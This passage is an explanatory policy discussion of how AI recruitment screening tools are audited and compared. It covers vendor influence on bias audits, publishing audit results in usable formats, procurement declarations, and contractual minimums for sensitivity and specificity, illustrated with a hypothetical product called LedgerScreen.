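Independent audits differ in how much control they leave the vendor. Gem ran its own bias tests, and BABL AI audited them by inspecting documents, interviewing employees and looking at samples of the data. An audit like this can catch false statements and calculation errors, but Gem still chose the data. For LedgerScreen, the laboratory chose the applications and reran the tests itself, which leaves the vendor less room to influence the result.

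The vendor still pays the laboratory. Eightfold AI points out that its auditor's fees are fixed and don't depend on the opinion. That removes one incentive to give a favorable opinion, but an auditor who fails a client may not be hired again. Gerchick and colleagues found an auditor that rated tools as having passed various standards, but no published audit in which it had failed a tool. Perhaps the failures stayed private, or clients fixed problems before publication. Requiring laboratories to register every test before it starts, and to publish whether it was completed, would make hidden failures easier to spot.

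Employers need a common format to compare products. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and extracting the New York audits, which appeared as reports, slides and web pages. Some companies had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend a central public collection, machine-readable files, version numbers for each tool and permanent copies of old audits. An employer could then see whether LedgerScreen 2.3 was better than 2.2.

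Buyers can require such a declaration before the law does. Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet* is a form on which vendors state their system's purpose and intended domain, among other things. A large employer could likewise attach the LedgerScreen table to its tender and reject offers that leave fields blank. CERRE proposes that the EU's instructions for use build on model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose, limitations and test results. A template for recruitment would also need the threshold, the reference standard and the permitted prompt, which a card for the model alone doesn't cover.

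### No minimum level

A vendor could complete every row honestly and still sell a bad product, because the AI Act sets no minimum accuracy. Setting one number for all screening systems would not solve this, because a vendor could reach a required specificity by testing on unsuitable applicants, or a required sensitivity by lowering the threshold until nearly everyone advances. A fair minimum would have to specify the sensitivity, the specificity, the test applicants and the reference standard.

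CERRE would compare the system with people or ordinary software, as described earlier, instead of using a fixed number. A system that fell short could still be allowed if its other benefits were important to society and the provider proved that they outweighed the risks. CERRE would count a level of accuracy as the state of the art only once it had been established for a reasonable time, so that a single exceptionally accurate product would not make all others unacceptable overnight.

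Nobody has a reliable accuracy figure for recruiters, but a product can already be compared with ordinary software. When LedgerScreen and the keyword filter screen the same applications and advance the same number of people, LedgerScreen advances 80% of the qualified applicants and the filter 55%. If another vendor's system advanced only 57%, an authority could ask why that system should be considered appropriate, and an employer could ask why it should pay for the system.

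An employer can also set a minimum in the contract. If it plans with a sensitivity of 73%, it could require the system to advance at least 35 of 50 qualified applicants in a local check before it is switched on, and reserve the right to cancel if a later check falls short. The contract should also specify the threshold and the required specificity, since the vendor could otherwise pass by advancing everybody.
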